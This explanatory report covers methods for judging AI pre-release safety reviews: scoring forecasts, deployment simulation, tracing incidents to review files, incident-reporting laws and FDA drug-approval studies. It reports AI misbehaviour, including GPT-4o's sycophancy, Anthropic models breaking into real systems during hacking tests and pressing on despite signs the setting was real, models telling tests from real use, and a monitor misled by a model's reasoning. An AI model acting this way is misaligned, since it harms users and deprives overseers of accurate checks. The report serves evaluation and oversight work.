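| April 20 | The team registers new forecasts from an improved simulation |
| April 21 | Team members look at the outcomes for the first time |
| Later | They correct two errors in the figures for the simpler methods |

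The paper's term, "outcome-blinded", describes the final set of GPT-5.4 forecasts more accurately than OpenAI's term, "pre-registered". The researchers registered that set after GPT-5.4 had been in public use for weeks. They had not looked at the measurements, but they could have picked up general impressions of the model.

Only the March 6 forecasts were made entirely before release, and they did not clearly beat either simpler method. Chance alone would produce an advantage over Challenging Prompts at least as large as theirs about 13% of the time. The figure was 0.6% for the April forecasts and 4.7% after the corrections. The researchers do not count the 4.7% result as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

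One correction was to the old rate for fabricated facts, which someone had copied as 74 instead of 267.7 per 100,000. The wrong figure made the prediction "same as last time" look much worse than it was. Evaluators should have the comparison figures checked before freezing them with the forecasts.

The work on earlier models was retrospective, including the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 9 of the 13 direction comparisons. The best result on missed categories was also retrospective. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers showed that their audit would have found it before release, but they already knew by then that it existed.

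The audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. The researchers had predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. A behavior at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and almost always at least 10 times. But the researchers assumed, without testing it, that the audit catches every behavior that appears at least 10 times. They could test this by planting faults and checking whether the audit finds them.

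### The gap between tests and real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder because models distinguish tests from real use more often and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organizations, advised on the report.

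The gap arises partly because models recognize tests and partly because test designers tend to choose difficult or extreme prompts. Such prompts are good for finding the worst behavior but don't show how often it will occur. Deployment simulation reduces both problems by using ordinary conversations. A GPT-5.2 classifier labeled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of conventional tests.

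The two remaining causes are that the simulation's technical setup may differ from the real product's and that people may use a new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again. Any difference between the rates in these new replies and the real rates came mainly from the setup. They measured the effect of the change in use by comparing the new replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the older conversations.

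The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulation's setup. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was technical differences in how they ran the model, which they have since fixed. Errors from the setup can also cancel out the remaining errors, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove the simulation was realistic.

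Copying the setup is hardest for *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with tools. The new model can't safely repeat old tasks on live systems because it might do the damage that reviewers are trying to predict. OpenAI instead used about 120,000 coding tasks by its own employees and had a second model simulate the tools' responses. A third model then tried to tell the real tasks from the simulated ones. At first, it picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original task, the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

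OpenAI has continued to use the method. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra raised about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. To turn this result into a scored forecast, OpenAI would have to publish the same measurement from real use.

Outside evaluators usually don't have a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more. This is better than guessing, but not accurate enough to decide a release on its own.

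### Rare catastrophes

Forecast scores are least useful for the most serious failures, which can be too rare to show up in testing. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million, but a product with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures in that time.

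Scoring probabilities instead of rates doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one reviewer gives each of 50 releases a 1% chance of catastrophe and another gives each 0.01%. If no catastrophe occurs, both have a Brier score close to zero. The clean record favors the more optimistic reviewer, but only slightly, because it would have a 61% chance of happening under the first forecast and a 99.5% chance under the second.

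If one catastrophe happens in the 50 releases, the two reviewers' Brier scores are nearly identical, at 0.0197 and 0.0200, even though the first reviewer had implied a 39% chance of any catastrophe and the second only 0.5%. The logarithmic score separates them better, at 0.10 and 0.18, but nobody should have to wait for a catastrophe to find out which reviewer to trust.

Evaluators can partly solve this problem by sampling risky conversations more heavily, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future work. Suppose the one-in-10-million failure happens only in conversations about computer security, which make up 1% of the total. If the evaluator draws half of a million-conversation sample from that 1%, about five failures should appear. The evaluator then gives those conversations less weight when calculating the overall rate, to correct for the oversampling. The method fails if the danger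 comes from a new ability that nobody used in the old conversations.

Reviewers can also forecast less serious events that may precede a catastrophe, such as an agent using a password it was not supposed to have. These events happen often enough to score the forecasts. But a reviewer who predicts them well may still be bad at predicting catastrophes, because the link between these events and catastrophes is a guess.

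*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* criticizes Anthropic and OpenAI for drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests of everyday use. It recommends claiming only that a model did better on the tests. The same restraint should apply to forecasts, since accurate predictions of the rates of harassment or fabricated facts are little evidence that predictions about biological weapons will be accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now acknowledges that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats simulation as one of several methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to make models misbehave.

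### Forecasts that change the release

A good forecast can look wrong if the company acts on it. For example, if reviewers predict a 30% chance of serious misuse, the company may add a filter, and then no misuse occurs. The forecast might have been right about the original version, but nobody will find out. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If no attack has happened since then, that doesn't mean the concern was mistaken.

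Refusals create a similar problem. If decision-makers refuse every release that Reviewer B rates at 40%, only B's 2.5% forecasts can be scored. B then looks the same as a reviewer who forecasts 2.5% every time, although B's high forecasts were the most useful.

In other fields, researchers sometimes keep forecasts away from decision-makers until the outcome is known. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a test of a model that predicts homelessness. In September 2022, the researchers used it to list 100 people at risk, while officials kept allocating rental assistance under the existing system. Within a year, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. Even this comparison was imperfect, because 12 people on the list received rental assistance anyway, which may have kept some of them from needing those services.

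An AI review body could hide its forecasts of minor misbehavior from decision-makers, but it would be wrong to hide a forecast of catastrophe from the people who could prevent it. For serious dangers, decision-makers should see every forecast, and the evaluator should then score only the one for the final version and mark the earlier ones as untested.

Changes after release can also spoil the comparison. OpenAI updated the standing instructions for its models after release, and the rates of many misbehaviours varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. An evaluator should record each change and its date and, where possible, score predictions against behaviour from before the first major change.

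### Errors that graders make before and after release

The study used versions of GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions as graders, both before and after release. This makes the two rates comparable, but a grading mistake can appear in both and cancel out when they are compared.

Suppose a misbehavior doubles from 5 to 10 cases per 100,000 replies from the old model to the new one. The grader catches 80% of real cases and also wrongly flags 10 harmless replies per 100,000. It therefore flags 5 × 0.8 + 10 = 14 replies per 100,000 for the old model and 10 × 0.8 + 10 = 18 for the new one. A simulation that predicts 18 will match the measured rate exactly, even though the true rate is 10 and more than half of the flags are false. The measured rate will also rise by only 29%, although the true rate doubled.

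OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that a test score for hateful content was misleading because it reflected requests to translate such text, which the company's policies allow. Graders can also miss deception because, for several categories, they rely on the model's written reasoning to show that it knew it was misleading the user. If a future model's written reasoning no longer shows this, the flagged rate will fall both before and after release, even if the model deceives people just as often.

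To check for shared errors, the evaluator can have people label a random sample of flagged and unflagged replies without knowing the grader's verdicts. Most unflagged replies are harmless, so that sample has to be large or focus on suspicious cases. A second grader from another company would also help somewhat.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an outside check of OpenAI's measurements that is now under way. In a six-week project starting in early December 2026, the nonprofit is studying how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviors such as deception. Its staff can read the models' raw reasoning and many records of past tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access and can ask for redactions, but Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined.

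## Tracing incidents back to the review

Evaluators can score forecasts only for failures that reviewers thought of in advance. When a model does something harmful that nobody predicted, evaluators can work backwards from the incident to look for where the review went wrong. One incident is weak evidence of how often a process fails, but it can show which part needs repair.

### From the incident to the review file

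The evaluator should define what counts as an incident before searching for any, because an evaluator who has already seen the cases may be tempted to leave out the awkward ones. For the invented Model K, the definition might cover every case in which the model entered a computer system without permission, whether or not it did damage. Harmless cases are worth including because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

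The evaluator next links each incident to the exact model version and that version's review file. As in the decision register, a product name is not enough. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. If the version involved has no review file, that is an important finding in itself.

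At least two people who had no part in the decision should then read the file separately and assign a cause. The original reviewers can answer factual questions but should not choose the cause, because they have a reason to prefer "nobody had a test for this" to "we knew and released it anyway".

### Five causes

| Cause | What the file shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested | The danger was part of the review's job, but no test covered it | Add a test, and look for similar gaps |
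| Tested and missed | A test covered the danger but did not reveal it, or nobody noticed the result | Improve the test or the way people read its results |
| Found but overruled | Someone reported the problem, and the decision-makers released the model anyway | Change who decides, or which findings block a release |
| Changed after approval | The version in the incident differs from the approved one in a way that matters | Review important changes before they go live |
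| Outside the remit | The danger was not part of the review's job | Widen the remit, or make someone else responsible |

A company that misidentifies the cause of an incident will fix the wrong thing. Suppose reviewers approved Model K in March, when it had no web access. The company added web access in May, and the model then broke into a website. A harder hacking test in March might not have prevented the break-in, because the company needed to review the change in May.

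Many incidents have several causes. The readers can pick the main one by asking which single repair would most likely have prevented the incident, and list the others as contributing causes.

Investigators should be free to conclude that the reviewers made no mistake. If reviewers correctly forecast a 3% chance of some misuse and the decision-makers reasonably accepted it, the misuse will still follow about 3 in 100 such releases. A review body that adds a new rule after every incident will get slower but not necessarily better.

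### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

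OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of the review. The formal tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. Some of the experts who try each model by hand said its behavior "felt" slightly off but did not identify sycophancy as the problem. The company considered holding the update back because of their remarks but released it because users had reacted well, a decision it later called wrong.

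The main cause was that OpenAI never tested for sycophancy. The experts' remarks are some evidence for "found but overruled", but nobody had told the decision-makers what the fault was or how serious it might be. A worry as vague as the experts' would not count as finding the fault in a test with planted faults.

The review's scope also contributed to the incident. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its measures of problems such as deception more to track progress, so even a bad sycophancy score might not have stopped the update. OpenAI promised to address both problems by adding sycophancy tests and treating bad behavior as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative.

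The user trial was weak evidence for a different reason. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable, and the trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to please users will tend to get good ratings from them, so a larger trial would have had the same flaw.

### Hindsight bias

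Whether OpenAI should have acted on the experts' remarks, which seem like a warning in hindsight, depends on how often experts feel the same way about good updates. OpenAI's account does not include this figure. If something feels off to experts about half of all updates, a rule to block every such update would stop many good ones.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the decisions that came before it. In a 1991 experiment by Robert Caplan and colleagues, 112 anesthesiologists judged the care in 21 cases in which a patient came to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points.

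The same problem affects public arguments about AI incidents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general called the July break-in at Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. That may be true, but it would be more convincing if security experts had reached the same view of those practices without knowing about the break-in.

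An evaluator can arrange this kind of blind reading. They mix the files of releases that led to incidents with files of releases that did not, remove everything written after each decision, and ask readers to look for serious warnings. The readers should not know how many of the files led to incidents. Here is an invented result:

| | Serious warning in file | No serious warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
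| Incident followed | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| No known incident | 12 | 18 | 30 |

The readers found serious warnings in 70% of the ten incident files and 40% of the other files. Someone who read only the incident files would conclude that reviewers had ignored these warnings, without seeing how common such warnings were elsewhere. Stopping every release with a serious warning would have prevented seven incidents and blocked 12 releases that apparently went well. With so few files, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 10% of the time.

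The incident-free files should come from the same period and kinds of product as the incident files, or readers may guess which are which. Some may belong to releases with undiscovered incidents, which would make the warnings look less useful than they are.

Blind reading doesn't work for famous cases, because few AI experts could read the GPT-4o file today without recognizing it. The evaluator can start the blind reading before an incident becomes public, or use near misses that never made the news. If neither is possible, readers can at least write down the strongest argument for approval, using only what the reviewers knew, before they assign a cause. This is a weaker safeguard because the readers still know the outcome.

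### Anthropic's incidents during testing

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of them on July 30, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth on September 9. In every case, the model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

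The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic later found that its product filters for hacking would have blocked the three incidents it checked. The incidents alone don't show that any release was a false approval, because a submission includes its safeguards. They can still be used to check Anthropic's assessment of the models themselves, and Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe.

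The open internet connection and the models' behavior need separate explanations. A review of a model's behavior would not normally cover the security of a partner's test environment, so the connection is best classified as outside the review's remit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's security work had missed evaluations, especially those in third-party environments. Anthropic has since asked partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default, verify the block before each evaluation and monitor the tests live.

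The models' behavior best fits "never tested", because Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has now added one to its pre-release tests. "Tested and missed" arguably fits too, because the company had already seen and published milder examples of the same behavior but had not realized how serious the consequences could be.

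The decision to release one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, is harder to classify. Anthropic trained two versions. One included some early training exercises intended to improve alignment, and the other left them out, partly because weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor alignment.

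"Tested and missed" seems fairer than "found but overruled", because the tests could not show whether the drop was real. Someone who knows about the later incident could easily choose the second label, but a small drop within normal variation is barely a finding, and a company that stopped for every such drop would release very little. Anthropic seems to see some of both, since it has expanded its tests and also promised not to accept this sort of compromise between alignment and usability in more powerful models.

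### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic revised its view of the cause twice in six weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Explanation |
|---|---|
| July 30 | Mainly an operational failure: the models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation |
| August 31 | A failure of operational security, plus two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a task |
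| September 9 | The misconfiguration exposed misaligned behavior, and pre-release auditing had failed to reveal it |

In July, Anthropic had relied heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what the model believed. For the September assessment, researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the original had clearly done so for only about 1%. The researchers also reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the setting was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might be real, but carried on about as often as before. It mostly stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

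Another encouraging finding from July also weakened. The newest of the three models had stopped when it realized its target was real, which Anthropic took as a tentative sign of progress. When researchers reran that incident, the model usually continued its attack, so the original result may have been luck.

If the evaluation had ended in July, the obvious response would have been to fix the test environment. Under the later explanation, training and the alignment tests also need to change. An evaluator should therefore date each assigned cause, record the evidence for it, and expect to revise it.

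The evidence in the GPT-4o case and this one also depends on what the companies chose to publish about themselves. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents independently, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

### How searches miss incidents

Anthropic found the incidents only because it searched for them, starting on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations before its first announcement, and neither had noticed anything. An evaluator who relied on complaints from victims would have missed both cases.

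Anthropic's three searches covered very different sets of transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did:

| Search | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 test runs | Three incidents |
| August | A set of transcripts that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| After the fourth incident | About 481 million transcripts | The same four, and no others of similar severity |

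In the July search, an AI agent looked for the relevant transcripts and missed some that also involved internet access. Employees found them while collecting material for METR. The record of the January incident had been in the company's files for about seven months.

The largest search began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. This search could miss an incident if the scan did not select the transcript or if Claude misjudged it.

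When Anthropic tested one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the setting was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. An evaluator should therefore run a search both with and without the model's explanations.

The largest search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but by the exact method, four out of four is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 40%. The people who designed the search also knew what those incidents looked like. Anthropic could get a better estimate of the detection rate by planting invented incident records among the transcripts.

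Two independent searches can also provide an estimate of how many incidents both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 incidents, another finds 10, and 8 are the same. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12, or two thirds, so its 10 incidents are probably about two thirds of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Together the teams found 14 incidents, so they have probably missed about one. The estimate will be too low if the same incidents are hard for both teams to find. The same calculation would be misleading for Anthropic's searches, because the later ones built on the results of the first.

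Companies often examine only a sample of their records. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on a sample of its test transcripts after the fact. The four incidents involved seven test runs in total. A random 5% sample would have had about a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of including at least one of those runs.

People can also dismiss an incident after a search finds it. In a related area, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use too long. The evaluator should recheck a random sample of dismissed warnings as well as the ones people took seriously.

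### Why incident counts need exposure

Incident counts, like forecasts, mean little unless we know how many runs could have produced an incident. In Anthropic's July search, 6 of 141,006 runs involved unauthorized access, or about 4.3 per 100,000. In the largest search, the figure was 7 of about 481 million, or 1.5 per 100 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because the larger set included many more transcripts from situations in which an incident was unlikely or impossible, not because the models had become safer.

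The best denominator would be the number of runs in which the internet connection was actually open. Anthropic describes the 141,006 runs only as ones in which Claude could have obtained access.

Raw counts can also make the wrong model look worse. Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the seven runs and Mythos 5 for one, but Opus 4.7 may have attempted the exercise more often. When Anthropic later put its models through a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 22%. Both rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, but they still allow a fairer comparison between the models than the raw counts do.

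The same applies to released products. If developers find 12 incidents in 60 million conversations with Model K and 3 in 5 million with Model L, Model L has a quarter as many known incidents but three times the rate. The evaluator also needs to know how much of each model's activity was examined. If Model L's developer checks every conversation and Model K's developer checks one in ten, Model K could well have the higher actual rate.

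### What reporting laws and public databases supply

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report each "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of incident:

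- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

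The threshold is so high that the best-known incidents of 2026 fell below it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state found the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incidents Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards did not trigger the law either. The public knows about these cases because the companies chose to disclose them.

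The law has not produced any official figures yet. The first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, under Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code. It will contain only anonymized totals, and the individual reports are exempt from public records requests. The law also doesn't require a report to name the exact model version or the review that approved it. Outsiders therefore won't be able to trace an incident back to a review decision, and even state officials may have to ask the developer for more information.

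California may widen SB 53. In August, OpenAI asked for the law to cover models still in training or testing, including behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose confidential information. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that include expanded incident reporting, but these are not yet law. The details matter beyond California because SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

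The EU's AI Act defines incidents more broadly than California does. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act has no equivalent of California's $1 billion threshold, so it should produce more reports, but no count of them appears to be public.

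Public databases are easier to use but less reliable. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* is an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Its AI-generated summary covers three affected organizations and dates the incidents from April to July, which leaves out the fourth incident, from January. It does not name the model versions or link to any review. An evaluator can use such entries to find cases, but should not use them to count incidents.

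Both regulators could make their reports much more useful by asking for the exact model version, a reference to its review file, how much the model was used and how the developer discovered the incident. Developers could supply these details confidentially, and the regulators could then publish how many incidents had each of the five causes.

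## Comparing approvals made under different conditions

Investigating an incident can reveal what went wrong in one review. To find out whether certain conditions make bad approvals more likely, an evaluator has to compare many approvals, usually in a *cohort study*. The evaluator lists every approval from a fixed period, follows them all for several years and counts the safety problems. They then check whether problems are more common after reviews that, for example, finished just before a deadline, took a fast route or relied on thin evidence.

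### The incidence rate ratio

Older approvals have had more time to run into trouble, so researchers count events per year of follow-up. The *incidence rate ratio* compares two groups:

incidence rate ratio = (events ÷ years of follow-up in group 1) ÷ (events ÷ years of follow-up in group 2)

Suppose 20 drugs approved near a deadline have 12 safety events over ten years. That is 12 events in 200 drug-years, or 6 per 100. Another 80 drugs have 24 events in 800 drug-years, or 3 per 100. The ratio is 6 ÷ 3 = 2, so events are twice as frequent in the deadline group. To get an approximate 95% confidence interval, the evaluator multiplies and divides the ratio by this factor:

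e^(1.96 × √(1/12 + 1/24)) = 2.0

The interval therefore runs from 1.0 to 4.0, so even with 36 events, we can barely rule out no difference. The formula also assumes that events are independent, but a drug with one warning may be more likely to get another, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

### New drugs approved from 2001 to 2010

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new *boxed warnings* (the most prominent warnings on a drug's label) and FDA safety communications. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the 222 products, or 32%, had at least one of these events. The median time to the first event was 4.2 years, so a study that stopped after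 two years would have missed most of these first events.

The researchers then compared event rates while adjusting for other features of the drugs:

| Feature | Incidence rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Approved near the deadline | 1.90 | 1.19–3.05 |
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 | 1.15–4.21 |
| Biologic | 1.93 | 1.06–3.52 |
| Psychiatric drug | 3.78 | 1.77–8.06 |
| Review shorter than 200 days | 0.46 | 0.24–0.87 |

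"Near the deadline" meant within 60 days of it, which applied to 52 products, according to a BMJ blog.

Drugs approved near the deadline had almost twice the rate of events after approval, but drugs with the shortest reviews had less than half the rate of those with longer reviews. Speed alone therefore doesn't explain the higher rate near the deadline. Reviewers may have made mistakes in a last-minute rush. Or straightforward drugs may have been approved quickly while difficult ones took until the deadline, in which case the drugs approved near the deadline were riskier to begin with and the deadline didn't make any decision worse.

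*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of 560 products approved from 2001 to 2019, gives some support to the second explanation. Among the more recent products, those reviewed for over 400 days had their first safety action in about a sixth of the time it took for other products. But safety actions also came earlier for small-molecule drugs than for biologics, which is hard to reconcile with Downing's higher event rate for biologics. An evaluator should be wary of basing policy on a feature that stands out in only one cohort.

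Findings are also mixed on whether drugs approved on less evidence have more safety problems later. *Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials* (Shepshelovich and Amir, 2018) describes a study in which cancer drug uses approved without randomized trials were more likely to need later label changes for common side effects. But Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs, Associated With More Postmarket Safety Changes* reports that drugs tested on fewer people before approval generally did not have more safety events afterwards.

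### Why a later warning may not be a mistake

A safety event after approval can follow a good decision. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000 and the company tested it on 3,000 people. The chance that nobody in the trials was harmed is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. Reviewers could approve the drug without making any mistakes and still need to add a warning once millions of people had taken it.

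The standard for a warning is also deliberately low. According to *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings*, the FDA requires one as soon as plausible evidence links a drug to a serious risk, without proof that the drug is the cause. Some warnings may therefore concern harms that the drug doesn't cause.

More warnings can be a good sign. Joseph Ross, one of Downing's co-authors, told the medical news site MDedge that safety communications show the FDA is following new drugs well. Downing was more careful, telling Brennan in an email for *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (2017) that the analysis could not show whether the "right number" of events was being found.

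A single figure of 32% therefore isn't an error rate. Comparing groups is more informative if people look equally hard for problems in each group. To count actual errors, independent readers would have to examine the review files, as they would after an AI incident.

### Approvals bunched before deadlines

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees that help fund its reviews, and the agency has promised in return to decide most applications by set deadlines. Missing a deadline is immediately visible and can threaten the agency's funding, while a poor decision may not be discovered for years.

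Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), tested whether deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the chance of approval in each month among drugs still under review. For urgent drugs, which had a six-month deadline, this chance was about eight times as high in month 6 as in month 4. By month 8 it had fallen almost twelvefold. This peak did not appear before the deadlines existed.

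Ordinary drugs provided an even better test because their deadline changed. It was 12 months at first, and approvals peaked in month 12. After 1997 it was 10 months, and the peak moved to month 10. It is hard to explain this by anything other than the deadline.

It is much less certain whether the bunched approvals were worse. An earlier paper by Carpenter and two colleagues, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008, compared 88 drugs approved near a deadline with 226 others. It reported serious safety problems (a boxed warning or a withdrawal) in 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. The FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five boxed warnings but said the agency had missed many too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. The corrected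 figures were 15% and 5%.

The FDA published its own counts for 88 deadline approvals and 226 others:

| | Near deadline | All others | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5 of 88 (5.7%) | 6 of 226 (2.7%) | 0.19 |
| New boxed warning | 10 of 88 (11.4%) | 19 of 226 (8.4%) | 0.395 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Neither result is significant at the usual cut-off of 0.05.

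The FDA also named the drugs, so combining its two lists and counting each drug once gives 13 of 88 deadline drugs, or 15%, the same as Carpenter's corrected figure. The dispute is about the comparison group, where the FDA's lists give 23 of 226, or 10%, and Carpenter's 5% implies about 11. The headline result depends on how to classify the dozen or so drugs that make up this difference. With 11 drugs, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 15% and 5% less than 1% of the time, but with 23, it would produce the smaller gap about 30% of the time.

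The comparison group is also flawed because it included drugs that the FDA had previously turned down, whereas a deadline approval, by the FDA's definition, had to come in the first review cycle. Of the 19 drugs in the comparison group with a new boxed warning, 16 had needed two or three cycles. Such drugs may be unusually risky, and including them would hide some of any deadline effect. It would be fairer to compare deadline approvals only with other first-cycle approvals.

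In the 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues analyzed 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, the drug's novelty and other features. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a new boxed warning were 3.27 times as high, and those of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the increase is better established than its size.

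The researchers also suggested two ways deadlines could do harm. FDA staff had told government inspectors that they rushed to finish drug labels at the end of a review, and drugs reviewed under the deadline system were less likely to go before an outside advisory committee. But the researchers could not rule out that drugs approved near deadlines differed in some unmeasured way.

Informal deadlines help with that problem, because the end of the year is unrelated to how difficult a drug is to review. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that December accounted for 15% of US approvals and 21% of those in their international sample, compared with 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects, including deaths. The researchers found no sign that December's drugs were more complex or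 that companies had timed their applications to get a December review. Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them, so the researchers also ran checks on US data that accounted for usage.

The finding that approvals bunch near deadlines still holds after the dispute. A link between deadline approvals and later safety problems also seems more likely than not, since Downing's team found one in a cohort that extended to 2010. That cohort shares several years of approvals with Carpenter's, so it isn't fully independent confirmation, and Cohen and colleagues cite two papers that challenge Carpenter's original result. Downing's ratio of 1.90 is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than the 2008 paper's original figures, which implied a ratio of almost five. None of these studies establishes that the drugs should have been refused, and some might only have needed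 a better label.

### Accelerated approval and the missing comparison group

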